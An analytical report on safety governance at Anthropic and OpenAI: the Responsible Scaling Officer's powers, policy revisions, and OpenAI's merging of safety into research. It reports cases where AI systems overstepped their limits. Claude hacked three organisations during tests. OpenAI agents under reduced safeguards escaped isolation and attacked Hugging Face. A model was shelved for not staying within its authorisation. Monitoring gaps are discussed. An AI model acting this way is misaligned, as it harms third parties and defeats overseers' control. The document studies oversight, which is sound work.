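The current officeholder is harder to identify. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" and gives no name. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's public changelog mentions no change to the officer's duties in its summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3, so the account below follows version 3.0.

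The NeuronFeed profile lists Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024. But in a statement on 5 November 2026, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that he leads much of Anthropic's safety work and promised a report on how the company measures up to the RSP. He did not say that he was the Responsible Scaling Officer. NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*, also undated, describes him as chief architect since October 2025, working on pre-training, the long first stage of training a model. If both descriptions are current, he too combines safety work with building models.

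Kaplan is the most likely holder of the role, but readers have to infer this from a third party's profile. This is a weakness in an arrangement meant to make one person responsible, and Anthropic could fix it by naming the officer in the policy.

### What the officer decides

Version 3.0 makes the RSO responsible for implementing the policy and lists six duties, while allowing for others:

- propose updates to the policy as needed;
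- approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, using Anthropic's risk assessments;
- review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- oversee the policy's implementation, including whether it has sufficient resources;
- receive and address reports that Anthropic may have broken the policy;
- make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply it.

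The most important approval is for the Risk Report, which Anthropic has committed to publishing every three to six months. The report describes the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards against those dangers, and the case for continuing to train and deploy the models. Internal experts draft it, and separate internal reviewers look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the RSO then jointly make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it.

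The board usually learns of the decision afterwards. The chief executive and the RSO must promptly send it the report, their decision and the internal reviewers' comments, with copies to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of the directors. A decision to go ahead needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only if it depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' models already create. Version 3.0 does not specify how heavy that reliance must be, and the RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy, so the RSO probably has some say in when the board gets a vote.

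The chief executive and the RSO also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The RSO, who carries out the rules, is therefore one of the two people who can propose relaxing them. That makes sense for a policy that needs frequent technical revision, but it also means that an RSO who finds a rule inconvenient can propose a new one instead of enforcing it.

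### How the office does on the six tests

Read literally, the policy lets the RSO stop a decision that needs both approvals by withholding one. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and it leaves open which development decisions are "relevant". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the veto points among the few commitments in version 3.0 that seem to matter, and lists them as belonging to the "CSO, CEO, board and LTBT". CSO is the usual abbreviation for Kaplan's research title, but the policy gives the approval to the RSO. This may be a slip, but it suggests that even an attentive reader can easily merge the two jobs.

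Version 3.0 of the RSP doesn't reserve working hours for the officer role, but Anthropic has given the officer staff. AI Productivity reported that when Kaplan took over, the company was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling. Below that level, a 2024 Anthropic job advertisement sought a risk manager for the Responsible Scaling team, who would track the main threats to meeting the RSP's commitments, run "fire drills" to find flaws in its procedures, and help the officer brief the company's executives.

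Full-time staff can collect the evidence and chase late evaluations, which leaves the officer to read, question and decide. This deals with the shortage of time much better than an engineer can with 40 reviews to do in a fifth of a quarter. But the officer cannot delegate the decision in the same way. A chief science officer who skims a long Risk Report on the evening before a launch has the same formal authority as one who spends a week on it, and outsiders would see the same approval. Under this arrangement, the people with the most time for the policy also do not make the final decision.

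Version 3.0 does not specify whom the RSO reports to. Staff must be able to report violations to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, which suggests that some executives might. Both people known to have held the role are co-founders, which makes them hard to punish for an unwelcome finding. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, explains that the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on certain matters. A co-founder who blocked a release would risk friendships and influence but probably not a livelihood, unlike the junior ethics workers who feared having to blow the whistle.

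Being a co-founder also gives the officer a large financial interest in the company's success. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company reached a valuation of $2 trillion that day and was worth around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Under version 3.0 of the policy, neither the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family tie, a romantic relationship or a shared home with anyone who works there. A co-founder who owns part of the company would fail the financial condition. The officer's approval is therefore far from independent assurance, though nobody would expect an employee to be as independent as an outside reviewer.

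### Judging research that one helps to lead

Technical knowledge is a strong reason to give the office to a chief scientist. Version 2.0 required a full round of safety tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which roughly means computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Kaplan would already understand that measure. A research leader can also recognise when an evaluation understates a model's abilities.

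The officer's hardest decisions now involve judgement more than measurement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It acknowledged in the same announcement that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Subjective assessments leave more room for the pressure that Andrew Hopkins described in industrial safety, where having a stake in the quick answer affects how large the risk looks. That pressure could influence an officer who also leads research without the officer noticing.

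Anthropic responded to the uncertainty with some caution. It had already committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not rely only on the threshold decision, and it published one for Opus 4.6. That is a sensible way to handle a doubtful measurement, though Anthropic still released the model.

Version 3.0 puts some checks on the officer's judgement. The internal reviewers are separate from the people who write the Risk Report, and Anthropic shares the final, unredacted report with staff who have regular clearance. Many people who understand the models can therefore see the reasoning and complain about it. These checks would work better against an obviously wrong approval than in a close case, where people are likely to defer to the officer's technical reputation.

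### Lapses and disputed commitments, 2023 to 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four ways it had not met the letter of the rules. It had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read to require an update. Some evaluations did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that a model was a safe distance (a sixfold increase in scale) from a dangerous capability.

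Anthropic judged all four to pose minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, and the company said it had produced better evaluations. The missing techniques were potentially more serious because a weak test can make a capable model look harmless, though Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely. No outsider had forced Anthropic to make these disclosures, and it probably would not have made them if its policy existed only for show.

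Anthropic responded to one of the four lapses by systematically tracking gaps in its testing techniques. For the other three, it changed the policy. It doubled the evaluation interval to six months, resolved the ambiguity about the placeholder tasks, and added a note that its methods could not yet give confident predictions about the sixfold margin. Each change has a reasonable technical explanation, but together they show that Anthropic adjusted its rules to its practice more often than the reverse, and the officer works on both.

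The next dispute came with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its strictest safeguards to that point. On 14 May, before the release, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the ASL-3 standard for security against theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been a realistic admission, since skilled employees are very hard to defend against, but the company made it just before it first had to meet the standard.

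Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised a different complaint on the day of the release, that Anthropic had not kept its 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later pointed out that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign" evaluations, which were still missing. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its website, but had not highlighted it in its main list of versions.

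Kaplan's part in the Opus 4 release is the best public evidence for the dual role. Obsolete quotes a TIME interview in which he said of attempts to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He was a research leader with an interest in the launch, yet he told the press that the new model might help people do great harm, and Anthropic released it with stricter safeguards. Anthropic says that the RSP led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests and that the ASL-3 safeguards placed a reasonable burden on its operations. The episode therefore leaves open how the officer would act if the burden were much heavier.

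San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, a regional news report in Spanish, relays Anthropic's own account of a gap in its safeguards, taken from the company's risk report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, some of the traffic that outside vendors used to collect human ratings of models did not pass through the filters for biological dangers. This traffic involved about 50,000 people and roughly 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic ran the filters on it afterwards, it found 1,197 potentially concerning conversations, or about nine per million exchanges. It checked the relevant ones by hand and found no clear case in which someone had gained a significant advantage towards a weapon. It still raised its estimate of the risk, because it had wrongly believed that the filters were on.

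Overseeing implementation is one of the RSO's listed duties, and this was a failure of implementation. A chief scientist's knowledge of models would be little help in finding it. Someone has to list every route by which people reach a model and test the filter on each one, and full-time staff are best at this kind of patient compliance work. Anthropic had been hiring such staff since 2024, so the episode does not prove that the officer's second job caused the gap, but it is evidence against the idea that a very senior officer is enough to make safeguards work.

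### Reporting a violation, including one by the officer

Staff who think Anthropic has broken its policy can report it anonymously or under their own name. The RSO receives these reports but may also have approved the decision being reported, so the policy needs a reporting route that does not depend on the RSO. Under version 3.0, at least one other executive also receives reports, and when a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

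Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any violation it confirms, and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, confirmed or not, and is told promptly about any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. In February 2026 the company issued staff a new version of its separate Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, which it posted publicly on 24 March. According to Anthropic, the new version adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option is useful because an employee may be unsure whether a decision broke a rule and may not want to accuse a co-founder to find out.

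This is considerably more than the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed could rely on. The weak point is that version 3.0 does not require Anthropic to give public notice of a serious confirmed violation, though the company may do so, or to publish how many reports it receives. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often staff use the process.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic also promises a third-party review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but does not assess the outcomes. Such a review could find that the RSO had never approved a report or that the board had not received one, but it would not find that the RSO had read the evidence too generously, a failure that also holding a research job makes more likely.

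### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended Anthropic's promise to stop unilaterally. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It still commits to delaying in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has yet to match them. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

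Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in the announcement. Capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one did not persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. The safeguards needed at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build. On this point it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the highest standard of protection against state hackers as "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

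Kaplan publicly defended the change. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the earlier commitments, also advocated it. He argued that specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals were better. Mowshowitz accepts in an earlier post that breaking the promise openly was better than breaking it quietly. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes later promises between AI companies and governments harder to believe. He reads version 3.0 as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because it depends on flexible arguments and the company can rewrite it at any time.

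Anthropic's argument about competition has some force. A promise to stop that the company expected to break would have been worth little, and withdrawing it in advance was more honest. But the RSO can no longer point to a published promise to stop after finding that a model has crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Instead, the RSO and the chief executive weigh risks against benefits, taking competitors into account. Because these decisions now depend more on personal judgement, it matters more that the RSO also leads research and the chief executive runs the company.

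The new policy partly compensates by involving the board and the Trust when the argument depends on competitors. It also calls for a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic has met some of these goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. A public deadline like this helps an officer get resources from colleagues, but the company can revise the goals, and they do not stop a release.

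A disagreement in November 2026 showed how much now depends on interpretation. Version 3.0 of the RSP treats a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relates that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report and the RSP, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. According to San Juan 8's summary, Anthropic judged in its risk report that Claude could not yet double the speed of progress by itself.

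The two positions conflict only in part. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, not with the policy's baseline, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The answer matters because a highly capable model can trigger outside review of a Risk Report and, if Anthropic is clearly ahead, a duty to delay. The RSO makes these judgement calls. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, stated on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, but it does not attribute the step to the RSO.

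### The incidents and delays of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests of its abilities. Staff had found the cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company then told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but later retreated from that position. Anthropic reported in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

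Anthropic took larger steps in the autumn, moving dozens of technical employees to work on alignment (making a model behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. On 30 November it announced that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run the models. A person with authority over both research and safety might find it easier to move staff from one to the other than a separate safety chief would, because the safety chief would have to ask for them.

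Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic would delay pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and that smaller research projects will continue meanwhile. The company also held back the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. It began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop others. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

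Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The earlier breaches may have influenced the company, but it has not presented the delay as a response to them. The delay also does not seem to have followed automatically from a rule. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz read the company's listing documents in October as saying that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own, but a month later Anthropic postponed its own training run. Version 3.1 of the RSP had already clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy does not require it.

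Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In October he had cited the delay of the Mythos model as an example. These are the best candidates for evidence that the RSO's authority has been used, because dates moved and the company gave something up. But the reports by Scripps News, Mathur, KTVU and Business Today attribute the November decisions to Amodei or to Anthropic, and none credits the RSO. The officer may have approved the delay or argued for it in private, since the policy gives that person a role in decisions about developing models. The public record contains no dated case of the officer, acting in that role, stopping or postponing anything the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

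## OpenAI's safety leadership and its merger with research

Anthropic puts one senior officer, who also has a technical job, in charge of its safety policy. OpenAI has usually set up teams for safety work, and in July 2026 it put those teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive.

Within three months of the change, OpenAI discovered that its models had attacked another company, and it also paused some of its training and shelved a model. These events are a chance to examine what the merged department did under pressure. Most of the evidence comes from news reports and company statements, which usually name "OpenAI" rather than a person as the decision-maker.

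### The Superalignment team's computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to safely build AI smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the company pledged 20% of its computing power to the team. Safety researchers need computing power to train and test models, so the pledge was meant to reserve some for their experiments, much as protected time reserves part of an employee's week for particular work.

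Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never got the compute it was promised, but gives no figure for the shortfall. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who had a grievance, wrote at the time that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

A promise of a percentage of compute is also easy to dispute later. If a company doubles its compute every year, a fifth of what it had when it made the promise is a tenth of the total after one year and a twentieth after two. Researchers who expected a fifth of all the company's compute could feel cheated by an allocation that managers thought generous. Outsiders could check such a pledge only if the company specified a starting date and a unit, and published how much the team used.

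Even with these doubts, the episode weakens the case that a senior scientist's rank will secure resources for safety. Few people at OpenAI had more scientific standing than Sutskever, its chief scientist, yet his team was short of resources, according to Fortune. But his case is unusual because he had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he may have lost much of his influence as a result.

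OpenAI closed two more safety teams after Superalignment. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks), resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved his team's members to other departments. In February 2026, OpenAI closed the 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company that summer.

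### Three heads of Preparedness

Preparedness, OpenAI's work on severe risks from its models, has changed leaders often. The company set up the team in December 2023, according to Obsolete, and its first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning, without a public announcement. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one person's opinion, but it implies that others held safety roles without having power in them.

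Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, managed the daily work. About eight months later, Candela left the post to become what he called an intern on a team building healthcare applications. He announced the move on LinkedIn in April 2025, three weeks after making it. The next day, OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which a company spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing.

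OpenAI then divided preparedness work among several teams, including teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations, the spokesperson told Obsolete. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, took over governance of the work. Its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had worked at OpenAI for five years and, according to the spokesperson, was in charge of deciding which safeguards a model needed.

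The chair of the Safety Advisory Group serves a one-year term, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But a chair who expects to return to an ordinary post within months has a reason to stay on good terms with the managers whose models the group reviews, because the chair may soon be working for one of them.

The arrangement was hard to follow even for employees. Another former employee wrote to Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised." That employee and most of their colleagues could not have noticed OpenAI breaking a promise they did not know about.

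In February 2026 OpenAI again appointed a single head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate" and reports that Altman planned to work with him on changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot of work to do and not much time. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian article drawing on the Financial Times, reports that by August he had moved to studying the risks of AI systems that improve themselves.

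None of the three led the Preparedness team for a full year. A new head needs months to learn what each product team is building and to persuade people to share bad news early. Two of the three later moved to jobs in research or products. OpenAI may have had good reasons for each move, but a younger employee watching could reasonably conclude that safety leadership was a temporary assignment.

### The merger of July 2026

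Johannes Heidecke told staff in the second week of July that he was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. The Next Web lists model alignment and evaluations of dangerous capabilities among his responsibilities. Wired first reported his departure on 10 July, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarises Wired's report.

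According to the same report, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and would become vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, would be interim head of safety systems and report to Glaese. A Substack commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, adds that Glaese reports to Chen. The commentary is a weak source, but its claim fits with Chen having announced the change.

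Chen gave two related reasons. He said OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which meant "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. This second reason addresses a complaint Ali and colleagues heard from ethics workers, who said they were consulted late.

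Shorter release cycles leave less time to fix the problems that risk tests find, and better coordination only partly solves this. If a full set of tests takes four weeks, a company that releases a model every twelve weeks has eight weeks for repairs, while one that releases every five weeks has one. Integration could help by starting the tests sooner and reducing the time lost in handovers. But if the tests need a finished model, they will still take four weeks, and somebody has to be able to postpone the launch. Under the new structure, a request to postpone would normally go through an executive who is also responsible for research.

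In published comments, Chen describes safety staff as "shaping" decisions, which is weaker than being able to refuse one. The Next Web reports that critics believe a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. OpenAI's merger brings safety specialists closer to the work, as Hopkins's design for hazardous industries does, but it also gives a research executive authority over them.

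Glaese already led alignment, and a head of research who understands alignment may take a warning more seriously than a product manager would. Her combined role is also easier to defend than a transfer of safety to the research department, because her title includes the word "safety", so Altman, the board and journalists know whom to ask about it. But her performance in research is much easier to measure than her performance in safety, because research can be judged by models finished and dates met. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, people in this situation put less effort into the work that is harder to measure.

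It is unclear whether the merger caused Heidecke's departure or the other way round. PYMNTS gives no reason for his leaving, and Chen thanked him warmly. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists three others in safety or ethics who left at about the same time: Achiam; Agarwal, who left in July; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year. It also reports the departures of the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, and quotes a source who saw the exits as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Because executives outside safety were leaving too, the safety departures alone are poor evidence of a dispute about safety.

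### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its duties to senior staff in existing teams. Dent (2026) repeated this on 17 August in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

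The Financial Times report and OpenAI's response agree on more than the headlines suggest. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) first followed the Financial Times, then added OpenAI's response and acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked for comment before publishing. She notes that nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams were assigned biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and OpenAI had not previously named the executive the work reported to.

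The reports support the following reconstruction of who answered to whom. It leaves out Heidecke's own manager, whom they do not identify.

| Work | Before July 2026 | After the changes of July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | Saachi Jain, who reports to Mia Glaese |
| Alignment | Mia Glaese, also a vice president of research | Mia Glaese, now vice president of research and safety |
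| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro, as head of a team | Separate leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks, who report to Saachi Jain |
| Mia Glaese's own manager | Not reported | Mark Chen, chief research officer, according to the Substack commentary |

OpenAI defends the arrangement on the grounds that the three subject leaders share a boss. Constantin objected in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. Both can be true, since Jain may have the whole picture while no team under her does. But she is also responsible for the rest of safety systems, so she has less time for Preparedness than a head with no other duty. A model might look tolerable in each of three separate reports but worrying when they are read together, and this arrangement relies largely on her to read them that way.

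The subject leaders may also have second jobs. OpenAI calls them "research leaders", and the Financial Times placed them inside existing teams, which suggests that they do other research too, though neither description confirms it. If they do, OpenAI now has dual-hatted roles at two levels, with Glaese at the top and the subject leaders below Jain. An engineer who spots a biological risk would then report it to someone with research deadlines, and any dispute that Jain could not resolve would go to Glaese, who also has research deadlines.

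Arguing over the word "disbanded" therefore settles little, because a company can keep or drop a team's name regardless of how much time people still spend on its work. It would be more useful to know how many people worked full-time on Preparedness in June and in September, and whether their new managers could give them other work. OpenAI's statement includes neither number.

In July, Jain was the interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent one, and by 18 August the spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety". If her appointment was still temporary, she was in effect applying to the executives above her for the permanent job during the same months in which she had to tell them about problems with their models. Some people would still be firm in that position, but a permanent appointment with a fixed term would make it easier.

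### Who was responsible when the models attacked Hugging Face

Wired reported the merger on 10 July. Between 11 and 13 July, models in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI must have designed the evaluation and its monitoring before Glaese took over the safety teams, so the new structure cannot have caused the failure.

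The incident is therefore better evidence about the older arrangement, which had separate heads of safety systems and Preparedness and did not prevent the attack. That is not an argument for merging, though, because the reports do not establish that either head controlled the test environment. In a large laboratory, the people who run evaluations, the security staff who isolate the computers and the safety staff who judge the results may belong to different departments, and each can assume that another is watching.

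OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) opens with a summary saying that models operating under reduced safeguards "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet." The summary names no team or executive, but some person or committee had to decide to reduce the safeguards and judge that the remaining barriers were good enough. Reducing safeguards is common when testing how well a model can carry out attacks, because that ability can't be measured if the model refuses. A safety officer with the authority to stop a test would be most useful when this decision is made.

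According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. During that week, nobody at OpenAI could have used any power to stop the agents, because nobody there knew what they had done. Authority over releases would not have helped either, because OpenAI was still testing the models and had not released them.

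This also weakens the argument that people close to the work hear of trouble first. The evaluation was part of OpenAI's own research, yet the warning came from the victim. Automated systems can do a great deal in a weekend, and being close to the researchers gives little protection if they are not watching. Continuous monitoring, like finding the gap in Anthropic's filters, is work for full-time staff. It needs people on duty and alerts that reach someone who can shut a run down.

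METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account, but as its title indicates, it focuses on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Accident reports in older industries often trace who received which warning and what they could do about it. A similar report on OpenAI's staff would show whether anyone saw an early sign, whom they told, and whether that person had the power to end the test.

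Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it restricted access to the research model and brought in outside security experts, according to a company statement quoted in TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company also promised more isolated test environments and "significantly more" investment in intervening quickly when models misbehave. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents, under which it would lean towards openness even when unsure how much an incident mattered, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. These measures improve the company's tools and habits, but they do not specify which executive is accountable if the monitoring fails again.

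### The pauses and the shelved model

On 18 August, the day it denied disbanding the Preparedness team, OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause together with new security protocols. OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra*, shows that the pause applied only to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and only to the part that prepares models for release. The company also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

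Press Trust of India reported that after another incident on 20 September, OpenAI said it would again stop work, pausing other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's head of safety said the company shelved the model because it did not meet company standards.

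These decisions lost OpenAI weeks of training and a product launch while it was preparing for a stock market listing and competing closely with Anthropic. They show that a safety department inside research can hold something up, contrary to the most cynical view of the merger. The shelved model is the strongest example of OpenAI using its safety authority, because a planned release did not happen and a safety executive publicly gave a safety reason.

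The head of safety gave the reason for the decision, but that does not show who made it. The safety head may have refused to approve the model and prevailed over colleagues who wanted to ship it. It is equally possible that Altman or Chen made the decision after seeing the test results and left the safety head to explain it. Reports of the two training pauses attribute them to OpenAI as a whole. Anthropic's record is also unclear about who decided, but its chief executive announced the delay there, so the safety head's role is more visible at OpenAI.

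The scandal further complicates the matter, because ethics teams in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues also gained authority temporarily after scandals. By late September OpenAI had admitted to attacking another company, and California's attorney general had opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. Almost any safety chief would have won more arguments than usual in those weeks, whatever the reporting line. A delay without a scandal or press attention, and with a competitor about to launch, would be much better evidence that the structure works.

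The timing also fits badly with Chen's hope that the merger would involve safety staff from the beginning, and not only as a final checkpoint. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have failed at something very like one, days or weeks before its planned release. Work on the model may have begun before July, in which case the new structure had little chance to influence it early. If integration succeeds with later models, outsiders should see fewer cancelled launches, because staff will have fixed problems sooner. But cancellations would also fall if safety staff had stopped objecting, and outsiders could not tell which had happened without dated internal records.

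### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and leaves room for up to 100 more. It makes its factual claims "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them to be true but has not yet proved them. No court had ruled on any of these claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case.

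The state relies on two laws. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models. The other covers public nuisances, which harm a whole community or a considerable number of people. California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation it proves.

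The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", although it had assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly monitored such tests. It also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If the state proved these allegations, this would be a clear case of decoupling. The introduction does not identify the policies or the people who were supposed to enforce them.

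The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. The state can win its case without establishing which happened, but anyone deciding whether to merge safety with research needs to know, because the two failures call for different remedies. If staff missed the signs, OpenAI needed better monitoring and more people to do it, and placing safety closer to research might help. If someone saw the signs and managers ignored them, the company needed a person with the authority to stop the tests, preferably one whose own work did not depend on finishing them.

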